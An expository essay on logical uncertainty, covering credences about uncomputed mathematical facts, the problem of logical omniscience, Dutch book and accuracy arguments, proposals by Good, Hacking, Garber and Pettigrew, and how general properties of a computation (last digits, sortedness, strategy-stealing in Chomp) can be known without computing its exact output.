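# Logical uncertainty: how a bounded reasoner can know general consequences without computing particular ones

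## What is logical uncertainty?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts. It covers conjectures that nobody has proved or refuted, and also the much more ordinary case of computations that nobody has run yet. Any reasoner without enough time to finish the reasoning is subject to it. Statisticians, philosophers and logicians have written about it since at least the middle of the twentieth century, and their usual example is a bet on a remote digit of pi.

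Suppose someone offers a bettor a ticket that pays one dollar if the 10^20th decimal digit of pi is a 7, and nothing otherwise. The definition of pi fixes that digit, and the bettor knows the definition. She may even know a procedure for computing the digit, but she can't run it for long enough. *Pi-high computing achievement* (Guinness World Records, 2026) reports a record of 314 trillion digits, which took a server nearly 110 days to compute, and the 10^20th digit is more than 300,000 times as far out.

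Ten cents looks like a fair price for the ticket. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks readers for the 10^100th digit of pi and expects them to give each candidate a probability of about 1/10. The reasoning is roughly that, when nothing else bears on a claim, one should go by how often similar claims turn out true. This rests on assumptions. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of pi's expansion in the long run, and according to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), a paper on decision-making with limited computation, it is unknown whether anyone could guess the nth digit better than chance in less than about n steps. Still, a bettor who was almost sure, without any reason, that the digit was a 9 would seem to be making a mistake that the ten-cent bettor is not.

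The standard theory of rational belief conflicts with this. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He noted that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking added that the problem is "entirely general", meaning that it concerns logical consequence itself and pi is only a vivid example.

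### The probability axioms and logical omniscience

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. One way to give the number a practical meaning is through prices: a credence of 1/10 in a claim makes ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The claims here are sentences, such as "the 10^20th digit of pi is a 7", and P(A) stands for the credence in sentence A. The probability axioms, in the form that suits sentences, are these:

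- Non-negativity: P(A) is never below 0.
- Certainty: if A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
- Addition: if A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Credences that obey the axioms are coherent. Among other things, coherence makes P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 1, and it makes logically equivalent sentences share a credence. (If A and B are equivalent, then exactly one of A and not-B is true, so P(A) and P(not-B) add up to 1. So do P(B) and P(not-B), which leaves P(A) equal to P(B).)

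Now suppose that A entails B, meaning that B cannot be false if A is true. Two lines then show that P(B) is at least P(A):

1. B is equivalent to "A, or else B without A", and these two alternatives exclude each other.
2. So P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A), which is at least P(A).

The rules of probability require a sentence to be at least as probable as any sentence that entails it. This is reasonable for simple entailments. For example, nobody should be more confident that it is raining hard than that it is raining. But the rule also applies to any theorem T of arithmetic, however long its proof. The proof is finite, so it uses finitely many axioms; let A be the sentence that joins them together. Anyone who is certain of those axioms has P(A) = 1, and since A entails T, P(T) must also be 1. Similarly, every sentence that the axioms refute must get probability 0. The assumption that a reasoner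 knows every logical consequence of its beliefs is called logical omniscience.

A perfectly coherent reasoner must give one of the ten candidates for the 87,653rd digit of pi credence 1 and the other nine credence 0, so a uniform 1/10 is incoherent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this by supposing that the digit is a 7. In that case "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so the reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of "1 + 1 = 2". The paper traces recognition of the problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

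The rules require logical omniscience because they apply whether or not anyone has noticed the relevant logical facts. The certainty rule covers every logical truth, and the addition rule covers any sentences that cannot both be true. On this account, a reasoner who breaks the rules through a simple mistake has the same defect as one who breaks them because the relevant proof is a billion lines long.

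The Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the early twentieth century, persuades many people to accept the probability axioms, but it proves too much when applied to logical facts. Someone with a credence of 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain should be willing to pay 51 cents for a dollar ticket on each. The pair costs $1.02 and pays exactly $1, so she loses two cents whatever the weather. Such a package of bets is called a Dutch book, and being open to one looks like a fault in the credences themselves. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the philosopher Ellery Eells's observation that a bookmaker can run de Finetti's kind of Dutch book merely by knowing a logical fact that the bettor does not. A bookmaker who had computed the 10^20th digit could sell our bettor a ten-cent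 ticket on a wrong digit. Her loss would be certain in the technical sense, because there is no possible situation in which she gets her money back, but it seems to show that the bookmaker had more computing power, not that she was unreasonable.

A large enough computer could calculate any given digit of pi, but no computer could make a reasoner fully coherent about arithmetic. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sound theory (the result concerns theories rich enough to describe computations). If there were such a distribution, a program could estimate the probability of each sentence and sort the sentences into likely and unlikely, with every provable sentence in the first group and every refutable one in the second. Logicians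 have proved that no program can do this sorting.

### Logical and empirical uncertainty

Suppose someone has tossed a coin and covered it with a hand, and nobody has worked out the product 487 × 639. A person asked whether the coin shows heads and whether the third digit of the product is even might reasonably answer "I don't know, fifty-fifty" to both questions.

The digit of pi and the coin under the hand are both already settled, but a person can still assign a credence to each, because credence measures the person's information. People often object at first that the digit can have no probability because it "already is what it is". The same is true of the coin, yet hardly anyone objects to a credence of 1/2 there.

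The cases differ in how the person could find the answer. Her uncertainty about the coin is empirical, because she has to look at it to learn which side is up. Her uncertainty about the third digit of the product is logical, because the two numbers and the rules of multiplication already determine the digit, and she could work it out in a minute with a pencil. She might instead settle it by observation, by reading the answer off a calculator or asking a friend, but the uncertainty is still logical because thinking alone would have been enough.

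Most real questions involve both logical and empirical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, because she has not had time to work out what the algorithm does, or for both reasons. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had earlier isolated the logical part in a similar way. Their abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), describes a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. They add that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this kind.

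Logical uncertainty arises even in the treatment of ordinary evidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences in the light of observations, requires the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis were true. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, points out that finding this probability requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. A meteorologist who has a detailed model of the atmosphere but no time to run it can't yet say how strongly yesterday's storm supports the model, because she hasn't computed how probable the storm was under it.

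A finite computation would settle any question about a particular digit of pi or a particular product. Some mathematical sentences cannot be settled this way, because the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the usual axioms for the whole numbers, if they are true of those numbers, neither prove nor refute a sentence that expresses the axioms' own consistency. More computing does not help with such a sentence, because the search for a proof and the search for a refutation would both run forever.

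The probability axioms rule out a credence of 1/10 that a digit has a given value, for the reasons above, but they allow a credence of 1/2 in an undecided sentence, because the axioms of arithmetic entail neither the sentence nor its negation. Even a logically omniscient reasoner could hold that credence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a matching result about logical inductors, which assign probabilities to logical sentences over time so that no efficient trader betting at those probabilities can make unlimited profit at bounded risk. A logical inductor's credence in an undecided sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

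A reasoner often does not know whether her axioms settle a given sentence. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking any one number takes finitely many steps. If the conjecture is false, a search through the even numbers will eventually find a counterexample, but if it is true the search never ends, and nobody knows whether a proof exists. A credence in the conjecture therefore has to cover both the possibility that some long derivation would settle it and the possibility that the axioms do not settle it at all.

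### Bounded agents and two levels of consequence

A bounded agent is a reasoner or decision-maker with limited time and memory. The bettor with a laptop and a free afternoon is a bounded agent, and so is the laptop if it runs a program that chooses bets. A bounded agent can have any level of intelligence. Even one far faster than any person would lack the time and memory to compute some digits of pi.

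Bounded agents can know something about a computation they haven't finished. In the earlier example, 487 × 639, the exact product, 311,193, is a low-level consequence, and so is the step 7 × 9 = 63. A low-level consequence is the exact output of a computation or one definite step of it. But anyone can see before multiplying that the product is odd, because both factors are odd, and that it lies between 240,000 and 350,000, because 400 × 600 is too small and 500 × 700 too large. These are high-level consequences, which are general properties of a computation or its output that many different outputs would share. Tens of thousands of numbers are odd and lie in that range. A reasoner can therefore be certain of a high-level consequence while remaining quite unsure of the low-level one, and for some computations this difference in certainty is enormous.

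"High-level" and "low-level" are descriptive labels with no standard technical definition, and the difference between them is a matter of degree. That the product ends in a 3 is more specific than that it is odd, but less specific than that it is 311,193. The same idea goes by various names. Garrabrant and colleagues write about patterns in logic, and give the example of a program whose outputs always stay within a certain range, a fact that a reasoner can learn without running the program on every input. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, applies the idea to agents. An observer may be more confident of the consequences of an agent's action than of which action it will take. A companion article, *Vingean reflection*, is about reasoning about a mind like one's own "on some more abstract level" when one cannot work out its exact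 outputs.

That last case can arise even in the bet on pi. Suppose the bet is on the 87,653rd digit, which a laptop can find quickly, and ten tickets are on sale at ten cents each, one for each possible digit. The bettor may run a program before she buys. If she buys blind, she expects to break even. If she runs the program first, she expects to pick the winning ticket and make ninety cents, so the program is worth up to ninety cents to her. She can work this out before running it, while her credence that any given ticket will win is still 1/10. A logically omniscient bettor would pay nothing for the program because she would already know the digit, so a theory that assumes omniscience can't account for the effort thinking takes or the value it has.

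The bettor relied on two things that the probability axioms do not supply. The first is her credence of 1/10. Hacking and others have proposed enforcing an entailment only once the reasoner has proved it, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that this does not settle what her credences should be until then. The second is her confidence that she should act on the answer she gets from running the program, whatever it is. We therefore need to explain where credences for uncomputed facts come from and how an agent can rely on thinking it has not yet done.

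## What coherence can be asked of a reasoner who has not drawn every consequence?

A bookmaker who has peeked at a covered coin can take money from a bettor who thinks heads and tails are equally likely. This isn't a Dutch book, because the same bets would have paid her if the coin had landed the other way. But if she is uncertain about a digit of pi, a bookmaker who has computed it does have a Dutch book against her on the usual definition, because the digit could not have been different. Much of the debate over what to ask of a limited reasoner is about whether this difference between the coin and the digit should count against her.

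### The Dutch book argument and its weak point

In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek describes a person who will either buy or sell a ticket at the price that matches her credence. A theorem then establishes that if her prices violate any of the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses her money whatever happens. The proof goes through the axioms one at a time.

- Non-negativity: if her price for a ticket is minus five cents, she will pay someone five cents to take it from her. She gets nothing back later, so she loses at least five cents.
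- Certainty: if her price for a ticket on a logical truth is 90 cents, she will sell it for 90 cents and then owe a dollar. If her price is above a dollar, she will buy the ticket and lose the excess.
- Addition: suppose A and B cannot both be true, and her prices are 30 cents for A, 40 cents for B and 80 cents for "A or B". She buys the "A or B" ticket for 80 cents and sells the other two for 70. She is now ten cents down, and she stays there, because any dollar she collects on the first ticket she owes on one of the others. If her price for "A or B" were 60 cents, the opposite trades would also cost her ten cents.

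The argument also needs the converse, that no set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955. Without this result, people who obey the axioms might be open to a Dutch book too. The last premise is that anyone open to a sure loss is irrational.

Defenders of the argument usually treat the sure loss as a sign of a fault within the credences, one that the person holding them could in principle detect by reasoning alone. They do so because the argument is easy to resist as financial advice. A person can turn down the bets, and she may have good reason to think there are no such bookmakers nearby. Hájek also notes that prices need not add up when the value of money to her isn't proportional to the amount. For example, two small prizes that together cover a bus fare home can be worth much more as a pair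 than separately.

But some sure losses don't indicate a fault in the bettor's reasoning. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H2O. If they are right, a bet that water is not H2O loses in every possible situation. Someone who took that bet before chemists had worked out water's composition would have lacked a fact but made no error in reasoning. Hájek says that the rationality in the Dutch book argument is an ideal, suited to logically omniscient agents and not to human beings.

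In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave another argument for the axioms, one that doesn't involve bets. It scores credences by their distance from the truth, for example by adding up the squares of the errors. Someone with credence 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain scores 0.5002 whatever the weather, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5, which is slightly closer to the truth in both cases. The same method can be applied to the ten sentences that each give a value for the 87,653rd digit of pi. A credence of 1/10 in each scores 0.90, and certainty about the right digit scores 0. If only the digit's actual value counts as possible, certainty about that value scores better in every possible case, so the 1/10 credences are open to the same criticism as the 0.51 credences. If all ten values count as possible, no other credences score better in all ten cases, and the 1/10 credences can't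 be criticized on these grounds.

So both arguments depend on a list of possibilities that neither provides. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds his account on this point and credits it to Ian Hacking.

### Good and Hacking: possibilities that thinking removes

I. J. Good had already proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950. He later wrote of "evolving" and then "dynamic" probability, which changes through further thought, without new observations. Pettigrew describes a logic student who has just learned to use truth tables, which list every combination of truth values for the parts of a formula. Her teacher asks her about Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), which is a logical truth but doesn't look like one. It seems reasonable for her to begin unsure and grow more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true, although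 the probability axioms require certainty from the start. Good's approach applies the axioms to the logical relations she has worked out so far, and gives up the idea that a body of evidence fixes a single probability for a sentence.

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) proposed judging a person by what is possible for all she knows. Pettigrew calls a possibility "personally possible" for someone if nothing she has seen, heard or reasoned out has yet excluded it. A set of bets shows her to be irrational only if it loses in all of these possibilities. The bookmaker who has computed the digit no longer has a Dutch book against our bettor, because his bets would lose him money in possibilities that she has not excluded.

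In Pettigrew's version, each possibility that is still open has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the possibilities in which it is true. De Finetti proved that credences escape every Dutch book over a list of possibilities exactly when some choice of weights produces them, and a later theorem gives the same result for accuracy. This requirement is ordinary coherence when the list contains all and only the logical possibilities, and it is weaker when the list is longer.

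Pettigrew works through a case with three sentences, which we can fill in with some arithmetic. Let N be a large whole number that a friend has written down, and take these sentences:

- A: 3 divides N.
- B: 5 divides N.
- C: N and 15 have a common factor greater than 1.

C is true exactly when A or B is, but suppose the reasoner hasn't noticed this. She then treats all eight combinations of true and false as possible, and she may assign any credences to A, B and C, even a lower one to C than to A. Once she sees the connection, she can rule out four of the combinations. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than their sum. Then she learns from a calculator that 15 does not divide N, so A and B cannot both be true. Her credence in C must now equal the sum of the other two, as the addition axiom requires.

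The weights also give the rule for revising credences. She strikes out the possibilities she has excluded and scales up the rest in proportion. If she starts from how often whole numbers in general are divisible by 3 and 5, the last step looks like this:

| Open possibility | Weight before the report | Weight after it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 both divide N | 1/15 | 0 |
| Only 3 divides N | 4/15 | 4/14 |
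| Only 5 divides N | 2/15 | 2/14 |
| Neither divides N | 8/15 | 8/14 |

Her credence in A falls from 33% to 29%, in B from 20% to 14%, and in C from 47% to 43%. Pettigrew shows that if no choice of weights makes a plan for revising credences fit this pattern, the plan is open to a Dutch book, with some bets made before the learning and some after. The rule applies in the same way to logical and empirical learning, since both exclude possibilities.

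The obvious drawback is that an entailment does not constrain a reasoner until they notice it. Sinan Dogramaci worries that this leaves a norm with no content, because for any sentence, there might be somebody who has not yet ruled it true. Pettigrew replies that the norm still binds particular people. He has derived the formula "if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p" many times in his logic classes, so he ought to be certain of it, and he would be at fault if some lapse left him only 50% confident.

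Other critics suspect that the old problem returns, because a sentence might be true in every possibility a person has left open without her realising it. Requiring her to be certain of it then seems too demanding again. Pettigrew answers that this can't happen, because she excludes possibilities by her own thinking and would realise that she had done so. This answer works only if the possibilities can break even simple rules of logic. Suppose she proved L on Monday and "if L then T" on Tuesday, but has not put the two together. For her uncertainty about T to be acceptable, there must still be an open possibility in which L and "if L then T" are true but T is false. She is therefore not required to be certain of even a one-step consequence until she has drawn it.

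That seems to excuse people who never bother to think. Pettigrew's reply uses a theorem about free information that Good published in 1967. If someone will revise her credences by the standard rule and then choose whatever looks best, she should expect, by her present credences, to choose at least as well if she gets the information first, and better on average if some result would change her choice. Thinking takes time, effort or money, so she ought to do it when the expected improvement outweighs them. Running the program was worth ninety cents in the case of the ten pi tickets, so our bettor would be at fault for refusing to run it if it cost twenty cents, but not if it cost five dollars. This also explains why we are harder on a logic teacher than on a first-year student who is unsure of the same formula, since the teacher can check it with almost no effort.

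Good's theorem works better for evaluating a reasoner than for guiding her. To apply it she needs credences about what her thinking would turn up, and working out the expected gain itself takes time and effort. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2022), in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience*, make choices about whether to think further central to their theory. They describe a mind as a family of credence functions, each of which guides different choices. As a person's attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical information become available to her, and she can weigh up what to attend to next. On their account, a rational person must be logically competent and must often think further, but she need not be logically omniscient.

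### Garber: learning that a theory entails the evidence

Scientists often have the evidence long before the theory that explains it. When Einstein completed his theory of gravitation in 1915, astronomers had known for decades that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's equations gave the correct rate, and most people regard this as strong support for his theory.

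The usual Bayesian account of support has trouble here. Let H be Einstein's equations and E the extra shift in the orbit. E supports H if P(H given E) is greater than P(H). But Einstein was already certain of E, and when P(E) = 1 the two numbers are the same:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H).

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty, which is known as the problem of old evidence. Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that Einstein did learn something new in 1915, namely that H entails E. Garber therefore added "H entails E" to the list of sentences that can have a credence between 0 and 1. Call it L. Here is one set of credences for someone who is already certain of E:

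- H and L: 0.15
- H without L: 0.15
- L without H: 0.10
- neither: 0.60

Before the calculation, P(H) is 0.30. After she derives E from H, only the first and third cases remain, and P(H) rises to 0.15/0.25 = 0.60.

Pettigrew shows why L has to be a separate sentence. Someone who is sure of E already gives a weight of 0 to the case in which H is true and E is false. If we represented the discovery as simply excluding that case, it would change nothing.

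Garber's repair keeps nearly all of standard probability theory, including the ordinary rule for learning, but it only allows learning L to raise P(H) and doesn't require it. If the four numbers above were 0.05, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.50, P(H) would still start at 0.30, but learning L would lower it to 0.20. The repair therefore needs a further explanation of why Einstein's credences should have been like the first set and not the second. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Ellery Eells found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution. Garber's reasoner also still has to know every relation that holds because of "and", "or" and "not" alone. This is already demanding, because thirty unrelated sentences have more than a billion combinations of truth values.

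### Impossible worlds and limits on effort

Some of the possibilities on Hacking's list could not have happened. In Pettigrew's example, the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. Euclid proved this impossible, but a student who has never seen the proof leaves it open. Philosophers call such possibilities impossible worlds, and they disagree about what these worlds are. To assign credences, we only need each world to settle whether each sentence under consideration is true.

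Logicians reached the same idea from the study of belief. In the standard model, which Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, a person believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible. If those worlds obey logic, she believes every consequence of her beliefs, because a consequence is true wherever its premises are. Logicians can avoid this result by including worlds that break the rules of logic, but they must then specify which rules those worlds may break.

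*Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen, 2015) describes Hector Levesque's attempt at a moderate version. Levesque replaced worlds with "situations", in which a sentence can have a third value besides true and false, and he counted a person as believing whatever is not false in any of her situations. In ordinary logic, q follows immediately from the premises "p" and "not-p or q". But in a situation where p has the third value and q is false, "not-p or q" also has the third value, so neither premise is false even though q is. Someone can therefore believe both premises without believing q.

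Moshe Vardi objected that Levesque's believers still reason perfectly, only in a weaker logic, and that real agents can't do that either. Levesque later found the system too weak in cases as simple as this one and too demanding in others. The problem seems to be general. If impossible worlds need not obey any rules, they don't limit belief or credence until the reasoner excludes some of them. If they must obey certain rules, the reasoner has to know everything that follows by those rules, however long it takes to work out.

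A better measure might be the effort that a conclusion takes. Klassen follows a line of work that sorts beliefs into numbered levels according to how much effort the agent would need to reach them. Such a system specifies what an agent would conclude after a given amount of work, and lets the agent decide how much work the occasion deserves. Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring similarly object that Hacking's theory fails to capture what ordinary people can and cannot infer with limited resources. Pettigrew regards their project as complementary to his own, because they explain how a person comes to learn a logical truth and he explains how she should then change her credences.

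Haim Gaifman (2004) instead asks for coherence only within a finite set of sentences, and counts only the proofs that a reasoner can write using sentences in that set. Suppose a theorem T follows from an axiom A by a proof with fifty lines in between. If the set contains just A and T, she can have a credence of 1 in A and 1/2 in T. If she adds the fifty lines, along with the sentences that link each line to the next, the set contains a complete proof, and she has to be certain of T. This account preserves the full probability axioms for the sentences she is considering, and makes precise how further thought places stricter demands on her. But her credence in T may have to change merely because she has started to consider other sentences, and the account doesn't determine which sentences she ought to consider.

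### Omniscience as an ideal

David Christensen and Declan Smithies think the repairs are unnecessary. In their view, ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, and human beings fall short of it. A standard can be correct even if nobody can meet it. A perfect score is the standard for a long arithmetic test even if every candidate makes mistakes, and we can keep that standard without blaming anyone for missing it. The standard of logical omniscience also gives people a reason to keep thinking, because each logical truth they learn brings them closer to it.

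Smithies adds that ideal rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the empirical world. One possible argument for this is that the truth of a tautology gives everyone reason to believe it, whereas the fact that a coin landed heads gives someone who has not seen it no reason to believe that it did. Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion from his own theory. If reasoning used no resources, Good's theorem would imply that an agent should do all the reasoning that could matter to her. Observing the world would still use resources. So an agent with unlimited time and memory should know all of logic but might reasonably leave some facts about the world unobserved.

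The two sides can therefore agree about the unlimited agent, but they disagree about whether her credences are a useful guide for anyone else. Consider three people who have not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi. The first gives each possible digit a credence of 1/10, the second is certain of a wrong digit on a hunch, and the third is certain of the right digit on a hunch. Only the third has the credences of an omniscient reasoner, yet only the first seems to have reasoned well. A defender of the ideal can reply that the lucky guesser has the right credence for no good reason, and that rationality also concerns how people arrive at their beliefs. This is a fair reply, but it means that the ideal has to be supplemented with the account a bounded agent needs, of what counts as good reasoning before the answer is known.

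### Why no program can be fully coherent about arithmetic

No program can meet the ideal even in arithmetic, because it would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible. The proof requires only that the program assign credence 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, with any credence allowed for sentences that are neither. It applies to any theory that represents computations, meaning that when a program halts with a certain output, the theory proves that the program has that output and no other.

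1. Suppose some program computes such credences. Then we can build a program S that sorts sentences. S computes the credence in a sentence closely enough to tell 1 from 0, answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2, and answers "no" otherwise. S always halts. It answers "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence.
2. Now write a program D that runs S on the sentence "D outputs 1" and then does the opposite. If S answers "yes", D outputs 0. If S answers "no", D outputs 1. (D has to refer to its own text, and a standard result of Stephen Kleene's shows how to write programs that do this.) Since S always halts, so does D.
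3. If S answers "yes", D outputs 0. The theory then proves that D outputs 0 and nothing else, so "D outputs 1" is refutable, and S should have answered "no".
4. If S answers "no", D outputs 1. The theory then proves "D outputs 1", and S should have answered "yes".

S is wrong in either case, so there is no such S, and no program computes the credences.

The sentence that defeats S can be decided, unlike the undecidable sentences Gödel discovered. D halts, so anyone could settle the question by running it. But S cannot work out D's result in advance, because D runs S as one of its steps. Adding the correct answer about D to S as a special case would not help, because the amended program would have a new D.

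The proof rules out a program that gets every theorem right, but not one that keeps improving. For example, a program could search for proofs every day, giving credence 1 to the sentences it has proved so far, 0 to those it has refuted, and 1/2 to the rest. Every theorem would eventually get credence 1 and keep it, and every refutable sentence would likewise get 0 and keep it. But no program can compute, for every sentence, a day by which its credence will have changed if it ever changes, because we could use those days to build S.

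But a reasoner that keeps every sentence at 1/2 until it is proved or disproved can stay incoherent forever. Suppose A and B exclude each other, and the axioms settle neither of them nor "A or B". All three sentences then stay at 1/2, although the addition axiom requires "A or B" to have probability 1. A logical inductor only has to prevent efficient traders from making unlimited profits against it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its credences nevertheless converge to limits that obey all the probability axioms. By the argument above, no program can compute those limits, so a computable reasoner is still incoherent somewhere on any given day.

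## Why can general facts about a computation be known before its exact output?

No program can correctly decide every statement of arithmetic, but a bounded agent can choose which facts to look for, and some take far less computation than others. For example, the 1,000th power of 123,457 has more than five thousand digits, so calculating it by hand would take a long time, but anyone who remembers a little school arithmetic can find its last digit in under a minute.

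Let x be the output of a computation, and suppose a reasoner has a list of every output it has not yet excluded. The low-level statement "the output is x" fits one item on the list. "The output has property S" is a high-level statement if many items on the list have S. If x has S, the low-level statement entails the high-level one, so it should get no more credence and can get far less. For example, there are 9 × 10^5090 numbers that have 5,092 digits and end in a 1. Someone who knows only that the power is one of these, and has no reason to favour any of them, is certain of the general description but gives each candidate a credence of about 10^-5091.

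The exact output x entails the general fact S, so a reasoner can establish S by computing x and checking that S holds. If the computation finishes, this means establishing S takes at most the work of computing x plus the work of the check. There may also be an argument for S that doesn't use x, and it may be much shorter.

### Arithmetic without the answer

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors. The successive powers of any number ending in 7 therefore end in 7, 9, 3 and 1, repeating in that order. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 4, the 1,000th power of 123,457 ends in 1.

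A logarithm gives the number of digits in the 1,000th power of 123,457. Since 123,457 is about 10^5.0915, its 1,000th power is about 10^5091.5. This lies between 10^5091, the smallest number with 5,092 digits, and 10^5092, the smallest with 5,093, so the power has 5,092 digits.

A laptop can compute all 5,092 digits in a fraction of a second, so these shortcuts offer little benefit here. But if we change the exponent to 10^20, the answer has about 5 × 10^20 digits, more than a million times as many as the record calculation of pi. The last digit is still 1, and the argument that shows this is just as short as before.

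### Proofs about a procedure

Suppose a program has to put a million surnames in alphabetical order. It takes them one at a time and inserts each into a second list, just before the first name that comes later in the alphabet, or at the end if there isn't one. We can prove that the finished list will be in order without looking at a single surname:

1. The second list starts empty, so nothing in it is out of order.
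2. If the list is in order before an insertion, it is in order afterwards, because every name ahead of the new one belongs no later in the alphabet and every name behind it belongs later.
3. So the list is in order after every insertion, including the last.

This program makes roughly 250 billion comparisons on a million surnames in random order. The proof takes three lines, even for a billion surnames, because it relies on how the program treats any name and so covers every input.

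A proof like this is reliable only if it describes the program accurately. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that a standard sorting program in Java was correct, and discovered that it would crash on certain long lists. The program relied on a condition that was supposed to hold after every step but failed on those lists.

The game of Chomp gives a stranger case, since the proof establishes that something exists without giving any way to find it. The board is a rectangular chocolate bar with a poisoned square in the top right corner. Players take turns to choose a square and eat it, along with every remaining square that is below it, to its left, or both. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses. Consider a program that searches every possible line of play and returns a winning first move, or "none" if there isn't one. On a board of 50 rows and 60 columns it would face more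 than 10^31 positions. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, set out the standard argument that the answer cannot be "none" on any board with more than one square. With the steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Every move removes at least one square and there are no draws. So in any position, either the player about to move can force a win or her opponent can.
2. Imagine that the first player opens by eating only the bottom left square. If her opponent can't force a win from there, this was a winning first move.
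3. Otherwise her opponent has a winning reply, which is to choose some square q. That reply removes q and everything below it and to its left. The bottom left square is below or to the left of every other square, so choosing q would have removed it anyway.
4. The board after those two moves is therefore the same as if the first player had simply opened with q. She could have done that, and her opponent would then have faced the losing position.

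The first player can force a win in either case, but the argument doesn't show which case holds or identify q in the second. It eliminates none of the 2,999 squares that might be her winning move on the large board.

Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument, and John Nash gave the first one, for the board game Hex. Bodwin and Grossman use a simple construction to show that such a proof may not yield the winning move, however closely we read it. They start with any two-player game without draws and add an opening turn in which the first player picks which side to play. She can now force a win, because one of the sides has a winning strategy. But to choose correctly she must find out which side that is, and this can be as hard as any question about who wins a game.

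They also prove that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard for a natural family of games that includes Chomp, even though the strategy-stealing argument shows that such a move always exists. In these games, players remove an item together with everything ranked below it, and one item ranks below all the others. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for such problems. Rectangular Chomp is a special case and might be easier. It certainly is on a square board, where the first player can win by eating the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and she then answers each move in one with the same move in the other.

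### What a search must return

Many programs examine a set of candidates and return the best. The result must be at least as good as any candidate we have checked ourselves. Suppose a program finds the last three digits of n^n for every whole number n from 1 to 1,000,000 and returns the largest three-digit ending. We can work out by hand that 9^9 is 387,420,489, so from one case in a million we know that the program will return at least 489.

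A better case to use is 999^999. Since 999 is one less than 1,000, any odd power of it is one less than a multiple of 1,000, so 999^999 ends in 999. The program's output is therefore at least 999, and no three-digit ending is larger, so it must be exactly 999. Here a shortcut gives us the low-level fact as well.

If a program searches a million numbers for the one with the highest score, we can check one number ourselves and know that the output will score at least as high, though we usually won't know which number it will be. This holds only if the program considers the number we checked and scores it as we did. If it examines only a random sample of the million, our check guarantees nothing. *Vingean reflection* describes a related attitude in the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue, who had good grounds to think that its search was directed at winning although they could not predict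 its moves.

### General facts that resist proof

Some very specific facts are easier to establish than general facts about the same object, although the general facts have been the easier ones in the cases discussed so far.

In 1995 Simon Plouffe, working with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, found a formula that gives a distant digit of pi without the digits before it. It works for hexadecimal digits, which write numbers in base 16:

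pi = the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2, ..., of (1/16^k) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)].

To find the millionth hexadecimal digit after the point, we multiply every term by 16^999,999. This moves the point 999,999 places to the right, so the digit we want comes first after it and we can discard whole numbers. One of the terms, for example, becomes −16^999,999/5. Every power of 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so discarding the whole number leaves only −1/5. The other large terms reduce to small fractions in the same way, and the terms beyond the millionth are so small that we need only a few of them. We add the fractions, discard any whole number again, and read off the first hexadecimal digit. We found the last digit of 123,457^1000 in the same way, by keeping a remainder and ignoring the rest.

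The formula requires adding about as many terms as the position of the digit, so computing the 10^20th digit would still take more than 10^20 steps. No one knows a formula of this kind for decimal digits, so this one doesn't help the bettor with the ten-cent ticket.

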